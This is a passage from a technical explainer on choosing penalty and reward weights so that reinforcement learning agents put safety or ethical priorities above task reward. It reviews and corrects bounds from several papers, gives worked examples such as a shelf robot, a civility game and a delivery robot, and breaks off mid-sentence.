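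We define the agent's planning horizon τ by γ = e^(−1/τ), so a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 9.5 steps, and 0.99 to about 99.5. The division then multiplies the penalty by e^(T_f/τ). The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the planning horizon, and can be very large when the horizon is short.

The paper illustrates this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, where it can rest. If it drives off the near edge instead, it earns 1 unit of reward per unit of time while it falls, then hits the ground and receives the penalty. From the near edge, the safe trip takes 5 units of time. The smallest sufficient penalty is exactly

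p* = τ [2 − e^(−5/τ)] e^(T_f/τ) − τ.

For a fall that lasts 1 unit of time, the formula gives:

| Planning horizon τ | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,405 |
| 0.2 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 |

Beyond a certain point, a longer horizon slightly raises the required penalty, because the agent gives more weight to the whole unpleasant trip across the shelf. With no discounting, the penalty has to exceed 6, the sum of the 5 units lost on the trip and the 1 unit gained from the fall. The duration of the fall has a much larger effect. At a horizon of 1, a fall that lasts 5 units of time requires a penalty of 295, and one that lasts 10 requires about 43,900.

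A reward can accidentally encourage an agent to fail. In another example, a simplified satellite has to settle at a certain height without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the designer rewards only the state in which the satellite is at rest at the right height, any penalty above zero is enough, because the satellite can reach that state from every safe state and gets no reward after failing. Designers often prefer denser rewards because they guide the agent more as it learns. A reward of 1 unit for being near the right height at any speed also rewarded satellites that were moving too fast to stop, and the penalty had to be 111. A reward that instead penalised high speed and fuel use required a penalty of 136, since it made some safe states less attractive than states from which failure was unavoidable.

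Those penalties are more than a hundred times the reward for one step. The discount factor was 0.6, so a nine-step delay alone multiplies the threshold by 99. A designer can therefore lower the threshold by changing either the task reward or the discount factor. *Safe Value Functions* shows that extra rewards in safe states and extra penalties in doomed ones never increase the bound, although they may change which safe policy is best at the task.

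The assumption of a common time limit always holds in a finite deterministic environment, because an agent that avoids failure for more steps than there are states must have revisited a state and could repeat that loop forever without failing. The assumption often doesn't hold in models with smooth motion. A marble on a dome takes longer to roll off the closer it starts to the top, with no upper limit on the time. According to the paper, such models are unrealistic on this point, since real objects near a tipping point fall within a bounded time.

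Determinism is the more serious restriction, because it excludes rare harm. According to the paper, the result should carry over to random disturbances as long as some policy is certain to avoid failure. A proof would have to account for the probability of harm, since ruling out a shortcut with a one-in-a-million risk requires a weight of a million even if a perfectly safe route exists.

### A bound from the range of rewards

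The formula from *Safe Value Functions* requires the value of the best safe policy, which a designer rarely knows before training. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, need only the lowest and highest task rewards, r_min and r_max, and a horizon H within which every doomed state leads to a violation. They again assume a deterministic environment. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state and pays a cost C at every step forever. Their lemma states that safe actions have a higher value than unsafe ones if

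C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The proof compares the best possible unsafe future with the worst possible safe one. An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, for a total of at most

[r_max (1 − γ^H) − C γ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, so its total is at least r_min/(1 − γ). Setting the first total below this one and solving for C gives the lemma.

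The proof is off by one step. An agent in a safe state needs one step to enter a doomed state and up to H more to reach the violation, so the exponent should be H + 1. Suppose H = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The lemma implies that any cost above 0.111 is enough. But at a cost of 0.12, an agent that earns 1 unit on each of the two steps before the violation ends up 0.93 units ahead of one that stays safe and earns nothing. The correct threshold is 0.235. The error is small when the discount factor is close to 1. With H = 10 and γ = 0.99, correcting it raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.117.

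A penalty of 0.117 is much lower than the penalties for the satellite, but the agent incurs it at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is equivalent to a single penalty of 11.7. With the corrected exponent, the lemma also agrees closely with the bound in *Safe Value Functions*. For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ten steps to failure, the lemma gives an equivalent single penalty of 21.9. The bound gives 22.9 if the best safe policy earns nothing from the worst safe state. They differ by 1 because the bound allows the agent one more unit of reward at the moment of failure.

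The term −r_max reflects the task reward that the agent gives up by failing. If the task reward is between 0.9 and 1 at every step, with H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is negative, so the agent stays safe even without a penalty because failing would forfeit later rewards. If the reward is instead between −1 and −0.9 at every step, the penalty has to exceed 1.01 per step, or the agent may fail on purpose to escape further negative rewards. Many standard tasks for simulated robots include a bonus for every step that the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus in their experiments so that the task reward would not encode the safety goal.

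They also outline an extension to random environments. It calls an action unacceptable if even the safest behaviour afterwards leads to a violation with probability p or more. It assumes that every unacceptable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. One condition on the cost is then

C > [r_max (1 − q γ^H) − (1 − p) r_min] / (q γ^H − p).

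The denominator is the smallest loss of priority value from an unacceptable action, discounted for delay, minus the largest loss that an acceptable action might cause. The bound works only if the denominator is positive. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can never exceed p, which would make the denominator negative, so no cost would satisfy the condition. The remark is true only if some action's risk lies at the boundary p. If every action carries either very little risk or a good deal of it, with a gap between, q can exceed p.

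With p = 0.01, H = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the required penalty is 1.24 per step if unacceptable actions lead to a violation at least half the time. If they lead to one only 2% of the time, it is 121. As q γ^H falls towards p, the required penalty goes to infinity. The bound therefore depends on how clearly the environment separates dangerous actions from safe ones, which a designer cannot determine from the reward function.

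### A bound from controllability

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) study a single environment in which the task may vary. An episode ends when the agent reaches one of several end states, some of which are unsafe. The environment may be random, and the agent may be unable to avoid unsafe states with certainty. The designer replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a penalty. The *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies as safe as possible for every task reward within given bounds.

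The team originally gave an exact formula for the reward that an unsafe end state should carry:

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}.

R_MIN and R_MAX are the bounds on the task reward. D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time any policy takes to finish an episode. C, the *controllability*, is the smallest difference in the probability of ending safely between two different policies. With rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 50 and a controllability of 0.01, the formula gives −5,000.

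The formula is again a ratio, of an upper bound on the task reward a policy can gain, (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D, to the least safety it can give up, C. Neither part of the theorem built on it holds as stated. The first part is that any harsher penalty makes the optimal policy safe for every task, and the second is that any milder penalty makes it unsafe for every task.

C is zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and almost every environment has such policies. For example, if a robot can safely walk around either side of a table, C is zero and the formula gives an infinite penalty. Policies that randomise cause the same problem, because an agent can follow the less safe of two policies as rarely as it likes. Randomised policies also make D infinite, because an agent can make the average episode as long as it likes by ending it with a small enough probability at each step.

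The first part holds under a narrower definition. Let C be the smallest nonzero difference in how often two policies reach an unsafe state, and let both D and C cover only deterministic policies that eventually finish. Suppose also that the range of task rewards includes zero. A policy that is less safe than the safest one then earns at most R_MAX · D in task reward, while the safest earns at least R_MIN · D. The less safe policy also reaches an unsafe state more often by at least C. So if the penalty exceeds (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D/C, the less safe policy's additional expected penalty is larger than any task reward it could gain over the safest one.

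The second part fails in a problem with a single decision. Suppose the task rewards lie between −1 and 0, and the agent chooses between a safe exit worth 0 and an unsafe exit worth −0.5. Every episode takes one step, so D = 1. One policy is always safe and the other never is, so C = 1. The formula gives −1, and −0.5 is milder, so according to the second part the optimal policy should be unsafe. But the optimal policy takes the safe exit, because 0 is greater than −0.5.

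A weaker version of the theorem, in which a milder penalty has to fail for at least one task, is more plausible but still false in general. It holds in this problem, because the agent would choose the unsafe exit if the safe one were worth −1. But if we add a 100-step corridor that has no side exits and ends safely, D rises to 100 and the formula gives −100. The corridor doesn't affect the choice between the two exits, so a penalty of −2 is still enough for every task.

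In the revised work, Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace the exact formula for the Minmax penalty with lower and upper bounds that depend on D and C. They also prove that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard. The difficulty of computing the diameter alone suggests why. In an environment without randomness, a deterministic policy that finishes never visits the same state twice, so the diameter is the length of the longest route without repeats, and finding such a route is a well-known NP-hard problem.

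Their algorithm avoids the calculation by estimating a penalty during training. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent version, in which the agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. The method adds no settings for the designer to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

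The difference in values is a reasonable estimate of how much an agent can gain, which is the ratio's numerator, but it leaves out the division by C. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 unit more than the safe route and leads to an unsafe state once in 1,000 trips. The penalty has to exceed 1,000, but the two routes differ in value by only about 1. The penalty can grow during learning and close some of this gap, because the agent learns its values from rewards that already include the penalty. A state where failure is likely therefore gets a low value, which widens the difference and raises the penalty. Whether it rises far enough depends on which states the agent visits, so the method is better seen as a practical rule than as a way to compute a sufficient weight.

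### Penalties that are too small or too large

Every penalty above the threshold gives the same optimal policies, but a very large one slows learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained agents on a short chain of states with a range of penalties, and the agents took longer to converge when the penalty was very large. When it was too small, the optimal policies ended in unsafe states.

Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off with simulated robots that learn to run without falling over. Their agent learns a model of its own movements, uses it to look ten steps ahead, and applies the lemma to the rewards it has seen so far to set C. On four tasks, it performed as well as or better than several other methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. When they set C by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations during training, but the robots learned to run more slowly. These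 violations happened while the agent was still exploring, and the lemma concerns only the optimal policy, so the experiment is evidence about caution during training and does not test the threshold.

*Safe Value Functions* attributes the difficulty to poor exploration and to numerical problems when one number is far larger than the rest, and suggests that designers will do best with the smallest sufficient penalty. A formula that overstates the threshold a hundredfold, as the controllability bound does in the corridor example, still guarantees a safe optimum, but the agent may take much longer to find it.

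In ROSARL's main small test, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. At each step, the agent slips and moves at random with some probability between 0 and 0.5. Without slipping, a fairly small learned penalty was enough for the agent to reach the goal reliably. As slipping became more likely, the learned penalty rose and the agent took a longer route, further from the lava. Failures still became more common because the agent started right next to the lava and could not always avoid slipping into it.

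The threshold does not rise steadily with the probability of slipping. Suppose the detour loses 4 units of task reward and the short route adds a risk s of falling into the lava. A strict priority requires the detour whenever s is above zero, and the penalty needed to enforce it is 4/s. That is 40 if the risk is one in ten and 4,000 if it is one in 1,000. If the agent never slips, the short route is safe, and the penalty only has to stop the agent from walking into the lava deliberately. A strict priority is therefore hardest to enforce when slips are rare but possible, and a penalty that works in a simulator with no randomness may be far too small for a real machine that slips occasionally. A learned penalty that grows with the noise could well be too low when there is little noise.

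The larger test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that have to reach goals among hazards. The team made the task harder by ending the episode at the first collision. They compared their method with an ordinary learning algorithm and two constrained methods, for which they set the limit on the cost of violations to zero. All three alternatives earned high rewards on short, risky routes that often ended in a collision. With the learned penalty, the robot collided far less often and still reached its goals, but it earned less reward because the task rewarded moving directly towards the goal. Earlier studies of constrained methods usually allowed a much larger cost, such as 25. The comparison therefore supports using penalties for strict priorities, but provides little evidence about how the methods compare when some violations are acceptable.

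All of these experiments treat every unsafe state as equally bad. ROSARL suggests scaling the penalty by severity, so that breaking a vase gets a smaller penalty than hitting a baby. If the penalty for hitting the baby is only just large enough to prevent it, the smaller penalty for the vase may not be enough to prevent breaking it. A designer who wants to rule out both has to set a sufficient penalty for the vase first, then scale it up for the baby.

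## How is the weight found, and what if there are more than two ranks?

Worst-case bounds can overstate the threshold many times over. A designer who can solve the MDP can compute w* exactly instead, because it depends only on the values that policies achieve. But even a small MDP can have more than a million deterministic policies, so a practical method has to find the largest ratio without listing them all.

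### The Ethical Embedding algorithm

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) turn the existence theorem into an algorithm called Ethical Embedding. It takes an MDP with a task reward, penalties and praise, and returns an ordinary MDP with a single reward.

The algorithm first finds every policy that is optimal for some weights (1, w, w), where the task reward has weight 1 and penalties and praise share the same positive weight w. In the drawing of the achievable set, these policies are the corners that the line touches as it tilts. This step uses an adapted form of *convex hull value iteration*. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) describes the original method as an extension of standard reinforcement learning that learns the optimal policies for all weights at once.

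Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, an estimate of the highest value the agent can get from there. To update a state, it adds each action's immediate reward to γ times the average estimate for the next state, and keeps the highest result. It repeats this for all states until the numbers settle. Convex hull value iteration instead stores a set of value vectors for each state. An update multiplies the next state's vectors by γ, adds the immediate rewards, pools the results for all actions, and discards any vector that no weight makes best.

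Suppose a corridor leads in one step to the start of the Public Civility Game, and that step loses 1 unit of task reward. The start has three vectors worth keeping, (4.67, −10), (2.27, 0) and (0.59, 2.4). Multiplying each by 0.7 and subtracting 1 from the task value gives (2.27, −7), (0.59, 0) and (−0.59, 1.68) for the corridor. If another action in the corridor led to (0, 0.5), the update would discard that vector, because (0.59, 0) scores higher than it at any weight up to 0.70 and (−0.59, 1.68) scores higher than it at any weight from 0.70 upwards. Discarding it is safe because an agent that planned to continue with a discarded vector could always raise its score by switching to one of the others.

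In the second step, the algorithm selects the policies with the highest V_N + V_E in every state. It doesn't need to compare their task values, because the first step has already excluded any policy that ties on V_e but does the task worse. Such a policy has a lower weighted value than the lexicographic optimum at every weight. This depends on the task reward having a weight of 1. Software that also allowed a task weight of 0 would keep the Wanderer, which bins the garbage but never reaches its goal.

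The selection is correct only if some policy maximises both V_N and V_E, as the theorem assumes. A designer can check this by solving the MDP twice more, once for the penalties alone and once for the praise alone, and comparing the two maxima with the selected policy's values. For the hospital robot at the red light, the maxima are 0 and 12, but the selected policy's values are −10 and 12, so the assumption fails.

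In the third step, the algorithm looks for a weight w at which the selected policies score higher than all the others in every state. Each comparison is an inequality in w, and solving it gives the ratio from the existence proof, which is 0.33 for Unethical and 0.70 for Regimented. The weight has to exceed the largest ratio, so the algorithm adds a small margin to that ratio.

Taken literally, the condition for the third step has no solution. At the goal, for example, all three policies in the civility game have the same value, so no weight makes one of them strictly better there. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues solve the inequalities only for the starting state in their worked example. To cover every state, a designer should skip comparisons between policies with the same value vector.

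Almost all the computing time goes into the first step, which takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies it finds. The algorithm then only has to sort these policies and solve one inequality for each policy and state. Usually n is much smaller than the total number of policies. Suppose a robot passes 16 junctions, and taking the shortcut at junction i earns i units of task reward and loses 1 unit of priority reward, ignoring discounting. At weight w, the robot takes exactly the shortcuts that earn more than w, so only 17 of the 65,536 combinations of shortcuts are ever optimal.

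### Raising the weight by ratios

Only two of those 17 combinations affect the threshold: the lexicographic optimum, which takes no shortcuts, and its neighbour, which takes just the most profitable one. A designer can find the threshold more directly by first computing the lexicographic optimum, which takes two ordinary solves. The first solve maximises V_e alone. The designer then deletes every action that falls short of the highest V_e in its state, and the second solve maximises V_0 over the remaining actions. The resulting policy has the value vector (U, M).

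Starting from w = 0, the designer then repeats three instructions:

1. Solve the MDP with the reward R_0 + w R_e, and call the optimal policy p.
2. If p scores no higher than U + wM, stop.
3. Otherwise, set w to p's ratio, [V_0(p) − U] / [M − V_e(p)], and solve again.

In the civility game, this takes three rounds:

| Weight w | Optimal policy | Its score | Score of Ethical | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
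| 0 | Unethical | 4.67 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | Regimented | 2.27 | 1.38 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | Regimented and Ethical tie | 2.27 | 2.27 | stop |

This works because the lexicographic optimum's score exceeds p's by [M − V_e(p)] · [w − r(p)]. If p scores higher, this product is negative, so r(p) is greater than w and the weight goes up. Each new weight is the ratio of a deterministic policy, and there are finitely many such policies, so the procedure must stop. It can't overshoot w*, the largest ratio. When it stops, no policy outscores the lexicographic optimum, so no ratio exceeds the current weight, which must therefore be w*. The designer then adds a small margin to break the tie.

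The robot with 16 junctions starts by taking every shortcut, and the average shortcut earns 8.5 units, so the next weight is 8.5. The robot then keeps only the shortcuts that earn 9 or more, which average 12.5. The next weights are 14.5, 15.5 and 16, and the procedure stops after six rounds. The procedure is a case of Dinkelbach's method, a standard way to maximise a fraction.

If no finite weight exists, the procedure never stops. For the factory that can release a dose of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the weight starts at 0, rises to 1, and then doubles every round. If the smallest dose were 1/1000, the weights would be the same up to 512, and the procedure would then stop at 1,000. A designer who has seen only the first few rounds cannot tell these two cases apart.

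### Bisection

Another method relies on the fact that a higher weight never makes an optimal agent worse on the priority. Let p be optimal at a weight w₁ and q at a larger weight w₂. Then

V_0(p) + w₁ V_e(p) ≥ V_0(q) + w₁ V_e(q),

V_0(q) + w₂ V_e(q) ≥ V_0(p) + w₂ V_e(p).

If we add the two inequalities, the task values cancel, which leaves

(w₂ − w₁) · [V_e(q) − V_e(p)] ≥ 0.

The first bracket is positive, so V_e(q) is at least V_e(p). The proof uses only the optimality of p and q, so it also holds with infinitely many policies or a curved achievable set.

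We can also see this on a graph. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the highest weighted value an agent can get from a state is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. If we plot this value against w, the slope is the optimal policy's V_e, which never falls as w increases because the curve is convex. The lexicographic optimum's score, U + wM, is a straight line, which the curve joins at w*. Each round of the ratio method follows the curve's tangent to where it crosses that line.

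Because V_e never falls as the weight rises, the designer can find the threshold by *bisection*. The search starts with one weight that is too low and one that is high enough, and tests the weight halfway between them. If the optimal policy there has V_e = M, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise, it becomes the lower end. In the civility game, starting from 0 and 1, the tests are at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.688, 0.719, 0.703 and 0.695. After seven solves, the designer knows the threshold lies between 0.695 and 0.703.

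A designer who has no upper end to start from can double the weight until the agent respects the priority. This may be enough, since any weight above the threshold works and the final weight is less than twice the threshold (unless the first weight tried already worked).

### What each method requires

Convex hull value iteration needs the transition probabilities, at least in its basic form. The ratio method and bisection can use any method that finds an optimal policy for a given reward, including a learning algorithm that works by trial and error without those probabilities. Both also need M, the best achievable V_e, and the ratio method needs U as well.

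The ratio method usually takes fewer solves, but it needs accurate values. The warehouse shortcut earns 1 unit and causes a collision once in a million trips. Doubling the weight from 1 takes 21 solves to pass the threshold of 1,000,000, whereas the ratio method reaches it in one step and confirms it with a second solve. But that step divides by the shortcut's loss of priority value, which is one millionth of a unit. If the designer estimates the loss from a million simulated trips, there is a 37% chance that none ends in a collision, which would make the estimated ratio infinite. Bisection only requires knowing whether a policy falls short of the priority, not by how much. That can be easier to establish, for example by checking whether the robot ever takes the shortcut.

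When the agent is a neural network, each solve is a full training run. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) explains that the 2021 algorithm relies on methods that don't work with the large state spaces and incomplete information of realistic problems. Mayoral-Macau's replacement, developed for games with several agents, first trains a reference policy that respects the priority, then searches for the smallest weight that makes newly trained agents behave as ethically as that policy does. *Safety embedding* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the search, a form of bisection, took 85.71% of the computing time in the original experiments. That is six sevenths, as one would expect if the search took six training runs and the reference policy took one.

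To speed up the search, Mayoral-Macau plans to try Optimistic Linear Support, which uses the policies found so far to choose the next weights to test. The method is designed to find all the corners of the achievable set, but a designer with a strict priority needs only the last one.

*Safety embedding* proposes skipping the search. Its reference policy comes from a lexicographic learning algorithm that trains a neural network on a weighted sum of a task loss and a safety loss, adjusting the coefficients during training. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues use the final coefficients as reward weights, so finding the weights takes a single run. They reason that if these coefficients led one agent to behave safely, they should do the same for others.

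This doesn't follow. The algorithm raises the multiplier behind an objective's coefficient when the current loss is worse than its recent average and lowers it otherwise, so the final value depends on what happened late in training and can fall below the threshold. In the civility game, an agent could learn to use the bin while the weight on praise was high. The weight could then drift down to 0.6, and a new agent trained with that weight would learn to walk past the bin. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues present the method as work in progress but report that it was effective in a driving simulator, where the agent controlled a car's throttle and steering. They removed all randomness from the simulator and leave random conditions to future work. The final coefficients can work in practice but aren't guaranteed to, so a designer should still check that an agent trained on the summed reward is safe.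 If it isn't, the coefficients can serve as a first guess for bisection.

### Three or more ranks

With more than two ranks, a lexicographic agent maximises the top objective, breaks ties with the second, breaks remaining ties with the third, and so on. A designer can set the weights from the bottom rank upwards, giving the lowest objective a weight of 1 and the next one up a weight greater than the threshold for that pair. The designer then treats the weighted sum of the two as the task reward in a new problem, with the third objective from the bottom as the priority.

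Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a workshop paper from 2023, use this construction to prove by induction that suitable weights exist for any number of ranks in a finite MDP. The result is correct, but the proof skips a step, and a designer who follows it literally can get the wrong weights. Suppose a delivery robot must put safety first, quiet second and speed third, and has three routes:

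| Route | Safety | Quiet | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| Garden | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The garden is the right choice because it is as safe as the corridor and quieter. But if the designer ignores safety when setting the weight for quiet, the stairwell is the best route on the two lower ranks. The corridor scores 5 units higher than the stairwell on speed and 10 units lower on quiet, so any weight above 0.5 seems enough. At a weight of 0.6, however, the corridor scores 5 and the garden scores 0.6. The two routes tie on safety, so no safety weight can put the garden ahead.

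To fix this, the designer first works from the top rank down, deleting at each rank the actions that do not maximise that objective. The designer then sets each weight using only the policies that remain after the deletions at higher ranks. With the stairwell deleted, the weight on quiet must be above 5. If the designer chooses 6, the two lower ranks together are worth 60 for the stairwell and 6 for the garden, so the weight on safety must be above 54. This method also repairs the proof, because a finite MDP with some of its actions deleted is still a finite MDP.

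The safety weight is so large because the stairwell is 9 units quieter than the garden and each unit of quiet already has a weight of 6. In general, the weights multiply from rank to rank. If an agent can gain 1 unit of any objective by giving up a thousandth of a unit of the objective ranked above it, the weights for four ranks are about 1, 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,000,000,000.

Weights of this size cause numerical problems. Neural networks often store numbers in *single precision*, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near one billion, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 64 apart, so adding 1 to a billion gives exactly a billion. If some violation at the top rank is unavoidable, rounding may hide which of two policies does better at the bottom rank. Rescaling all the rewards doesn't help, because the rounding error scales with them. The problem is less serious if the best policies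 have no violations, since their scores then contain no large numbers.

*Double precision*, which has about sixteen digits, is ample for four ranks. With six ranks, the top weight is 10^15, and the representable numbers near it are 0.125 apart. With seven, the top weight is 10^18 and the spacing is 128, so a single unit at the bottom rank is again lost to rounding.

### Several moral values

The thresholds multiply only in bad cases, and often much smaller weights are enough. The 2023 workshop paper gives an example with one state, four actions and three values, of which the third comes first, then the first, then the second. The last three columns show each action's score for different weights on the three values:

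| Action | Rewards | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) | Weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| a₂ | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| a₃ | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| a₄ | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 10 |

The right choice is a₃, which ties with a₂ on the top value and beats it on the next. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues offer the first two sets of weights as solutions. Equal weights also make a₃ the best action, but they rank a₂ last instead of second.

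The paper treats the agent's own task as one more moral value, *achievement*, and requires at least one other value to rank above it. A policy is ethical if it is lexicographically optimal for the whole order. Unlike the 2021 definition, this definition does not require a single policy to maximise everything, so an ethical policy exists in every finite MDP. For the robot at the red light, the designer would give norms and praise separate ranks.

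Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues intend their rule about achievement to prevent the ends from justifying the means, but an order with comfort first, achievement second and safety third still satisfies their formal condition. A car with that order would put avoiding bumps above everything else and would hit a pedestrian to save time.

Their algorithm again begins with convex hull value iteration, now for all positive weights. It sorts the resulting policies by the order of values and takes the first one, π*, as the ethical policy. It then solves a linear programme for all the weights together:

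minimise w · V(π*)

subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set,

where w · V is the weighted sum of a policy's values, ε is a small positive margin, every weight is positive and achievement has a weight of 1. The reason for minimising is that rewards may cost the designer something, so smaller ones are better.

However, w · V(π*) is a poor quantity to minimise. If the ethical policy has a value of zero on everything except achievement, w · V(π*) is the same for all weights, so minimising it does not favour small ones. If the ethical policy has a negative value on the top-ranked objective because some harm is unavoidable, raising that weight lowers w · V(π*) without limit, so the programme has no solution. Minimising the sum of the weights would avoid both problems.

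The paper's main example is a car that drives across a small grid towards a destination. At each step it chooses a direction and a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells. It gains 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. It also loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy patch. Two pedestrians walk around the grid, choosing crosswalks at random and sometimes pausing, so the car can't predict exactly where they will be.

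With safety first, comfort second and achievement third, the algorithm found 14 policies that are optimal for some weights. The ethical policy has an achievement value of 6 and no loss of safety or comfort. The policy that maximises only achievement gets 10, but has values of −20 and −7.5 for safety and comfort. The paper lists these two objectives in different orders in different places, so it is unclear which value belongs to which objective. The linear programme returned weights of 0.75 and 0.55 for the two higher ranks, and an agent trained on the weighted sum with Q-learning reached the ethical policy's values.

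Both weights are below 1 even though safety and comfort rank above achievement, so the size of a weight alone does not show which value ranks higher. The example is also an easy case, because one policy avoids every violation of both safety and comfort, so swapping those two ranks would not change the ethical policy. Moving achievement above comfort could change it, since the car might then drive over bumps to save time.

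The workshop paper tests only one order of the values. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), again uses a vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, and shows that the vehicle's ethical behaviour depends on the order of these values. Once the algorithm has found the policies that are optimal for some weights, trying a new order takes little computation. This set of policies contains a lexicographic optimum for every order, so only the sorting and the linear programme have to run again.

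### The cost of adding values

The 2023 paper measured computing time in WalkRoom, an artificial grid world with one dimension for each value. Moving along a dimension lowers the agent's score on the corresponding value, and the agent looks for the goal that requires the least movement along the most important dimensions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested two to nine values and two to nine cells per dimension, with ten runs for each of the 64 combinations. Half of the combinations took at most ten seconds, and 13 took more than ten hours.

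With seven cells per dimension, convex hull value iteration took the following times on average:

| Values | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 milliseconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 2.9 milliseconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 5.9 milliseconds |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 21 milliseconds |

Even in the largest of these problems, sorting the policies and solving the linear programme took about a hundredth of a second.

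Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of values. In WalkRoom, though, each new value also adds a dimension to the grid, which here multiplies the number of states by seven. From four to seven values, the total time grew about 3,000-fold. The number of states grew 343-fold and the time per state only about ninefold, so most of the increase came from the larger grid. With two cells per dimension, a problem with nine values has 512 states and took less than ten seconds.

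The paper's time estimates for other problems may therefore be too high. It estimates five hours for a standard test problem with three objectives and almost 700,000 states, based on the run with seven values. At the rate per state for four values, the same problem would take about half an hour.

Still, extra values do increase the computation needed for each state, because more policies are optimal for some combination of weights. In the earlier example of the robot with 16 junctions and one priority, each junction has a single weight at which the robot stops taking the shortcut, and these 16 points divide the line of possible weights into 17 intervals. With two priorities, each junction has a line in the plane of weight pairs that separates taking the shortcut from leaving it. Sixteen lines can divide the plane into as many as 137 regions, each with its own optimal policy. With three priorities,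 16 planes can divide space into as many as 697 regions.

A designer who has already chosen an order can avoid most of this work by extending the ratio method. The designer finds the lexicographic optimum, then solves the MDP at some initial weights. If another policy wins, the designer adds a constraint to the linear programme requiring the lexicographic optimum to outscore that policy, solves the programme for new weights, and repeats. The margin ε prevents any policy from winning twice, so the procedure must end. For the delivery robot, it takes three rounds if the programme minimises the sum of the weights. The stairwell wins when all weights are 1, the corridor wins after the programme lowers the weights for safety and quiet, and the garden wins once those weights are just above 45 and 5.

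## Does the guarantee survive when the agent learns only approximately?

The existence theorem applies to policies that are exactly optimal for the weighted sum. A learning algorithm stops after finite training, and the policy it returns is at best nearly optimal. If the weight is only just above the threshold, such a policy can disregard the priority completely, because the lexicographic optimum's weighted sum is barely higher than that of the next-best policy.

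### A bound for nearly optimal policies

Suppose w is above w*, and the agent learns a policy p that scores at most d below the best possible score, U + wM:

V_0(p) + w V_e(p) ≥ U + wM − d.

At the weight w* itself, the lexicographic optimum is still one of the optimal policies, so p cannot outscore it there:

V_0(p) + w* V_e(p) ≤ U + w* M.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task values and leaves

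M − V_e(p) ≤ d/(w − w*).

The shortfall in the priority therefore depends on how far the weight exceeds the threshold. The bound also holds for stochastic policies, and it can't be tightened in general, because when w* is positive, a mixture of the lexicographic optimum and the policy with the largest ratio meets it exactly. The first inequality also shows that V_0(p) is at least U − d, since V_e(p) cannot exceed M.

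For the Public Civility Game, where w* is 0.70, this gives:

| Weight w | Ethical's lead over Regimented | Ethical's lead over Unethical | Largest shortfall in V_e if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.024 | 4.72 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 8.32 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 20.72 | 0.0077 |

At 0.71, the weight that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used, an agent that walks past the bin in every run loses only about 1% of the best score. Their agent still learned to use the bin because Q-learning can estimate the values in such a small game almost exactly. At a weight of 2, walking past the bin would lose 58% of the best score, so a much less accurate algorithm would also learn to use it.

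How accurate the agent's estimates must be depends on the discount factor and the weight. If its estimate of each action's value is off by at most e, the action it picks can be up to 2e worse than the best one. Over all future steps, these losses add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 6.7e when γ is 0.7. To guarantee that the agent prefers Ethical to Regimented at a weight of 0.71, its estimates need to be accurate to within 0.0036, in a game where reaching the goal earns 20. At a weight of 2, accuracy to within 0.46 is enough.

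### What a large weight costs

The bound seems to recommend the largest weight possible, but d usually grows with the weight. The agent has to estimate both rewards, and the weight multiplies its errors about the priority. Suppose that d = 0.1 + 0.01w, where the first term comes from errors about the task and the second from errors about the priority. With the threshold of the civility game, the guarantees are:

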